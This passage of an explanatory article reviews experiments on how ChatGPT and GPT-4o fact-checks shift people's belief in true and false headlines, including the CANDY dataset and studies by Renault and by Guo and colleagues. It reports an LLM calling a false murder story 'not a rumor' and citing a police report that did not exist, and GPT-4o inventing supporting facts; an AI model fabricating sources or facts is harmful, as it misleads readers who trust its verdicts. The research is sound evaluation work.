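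Fact-checks by people raised discernment by 18 points. ChatGPT's verdicts lowered it by 4.5 points when people had to see them, a change that could be due to chance. These averages combine larger effects, some harmful and some helpful. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.8 points. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.1 points. Its correct verdicts on true headlines made people 11 points more willing to share them.

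Those estimates rest on only four, two and three headlines, respectively. People who chose to see ChatGPT's verdicts were also 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that it had correctly called false. This is weak evidence of harm, because those who chose to look may already have been more inclined to believe the headlines.

The two results are compatible because the advice was so different. ChatGPT 3.5 correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only three of the 20 true ones. It called four of the true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. The fact-checks written by people had raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points and hardly changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT was therefore accurate mainly on the false headlines, where readers gained little from help. GPT-4o judged 71% to 78% of CANDY's claims correctly, and the people in the best-scoring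 group could also search the web.

CANDY gave people a classification task and tools to do it with, whereas the Americans read a fixed paragraph under each headline and couldn't ask follow-up questions or look anything up. A search-enabled chatbot should do better on true headlines, since a real event usually leaves reports that a search can find. The experiment by Renault and colleagues fits this expectation, because a chatbot's fact-checks improved people's beliefs about as much as professional ones usually do.

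Readers can still be misled when a confident verdict is wrong. CANDY includes a false claim that a butcher in Jilin province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. An LLM replied that the story was "not a rumor" and cited a police report, but the police had found that no such case occurred. The phrasing of a claim also affects the answer. When Guo and colleagues turned claims that the models had gotten wrong into questions, GPT-4o invented supporting facts in only 14% of its answers, and it more often reasoned the claim through or said that it didn't know.

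Admitting ignorance may itself do harm, if the rise in belief after ChatGPT's "unsure" replies holds up on more than two headlines. Readers may take a long, hedged paragraph as a sign that the story has some truth to it.
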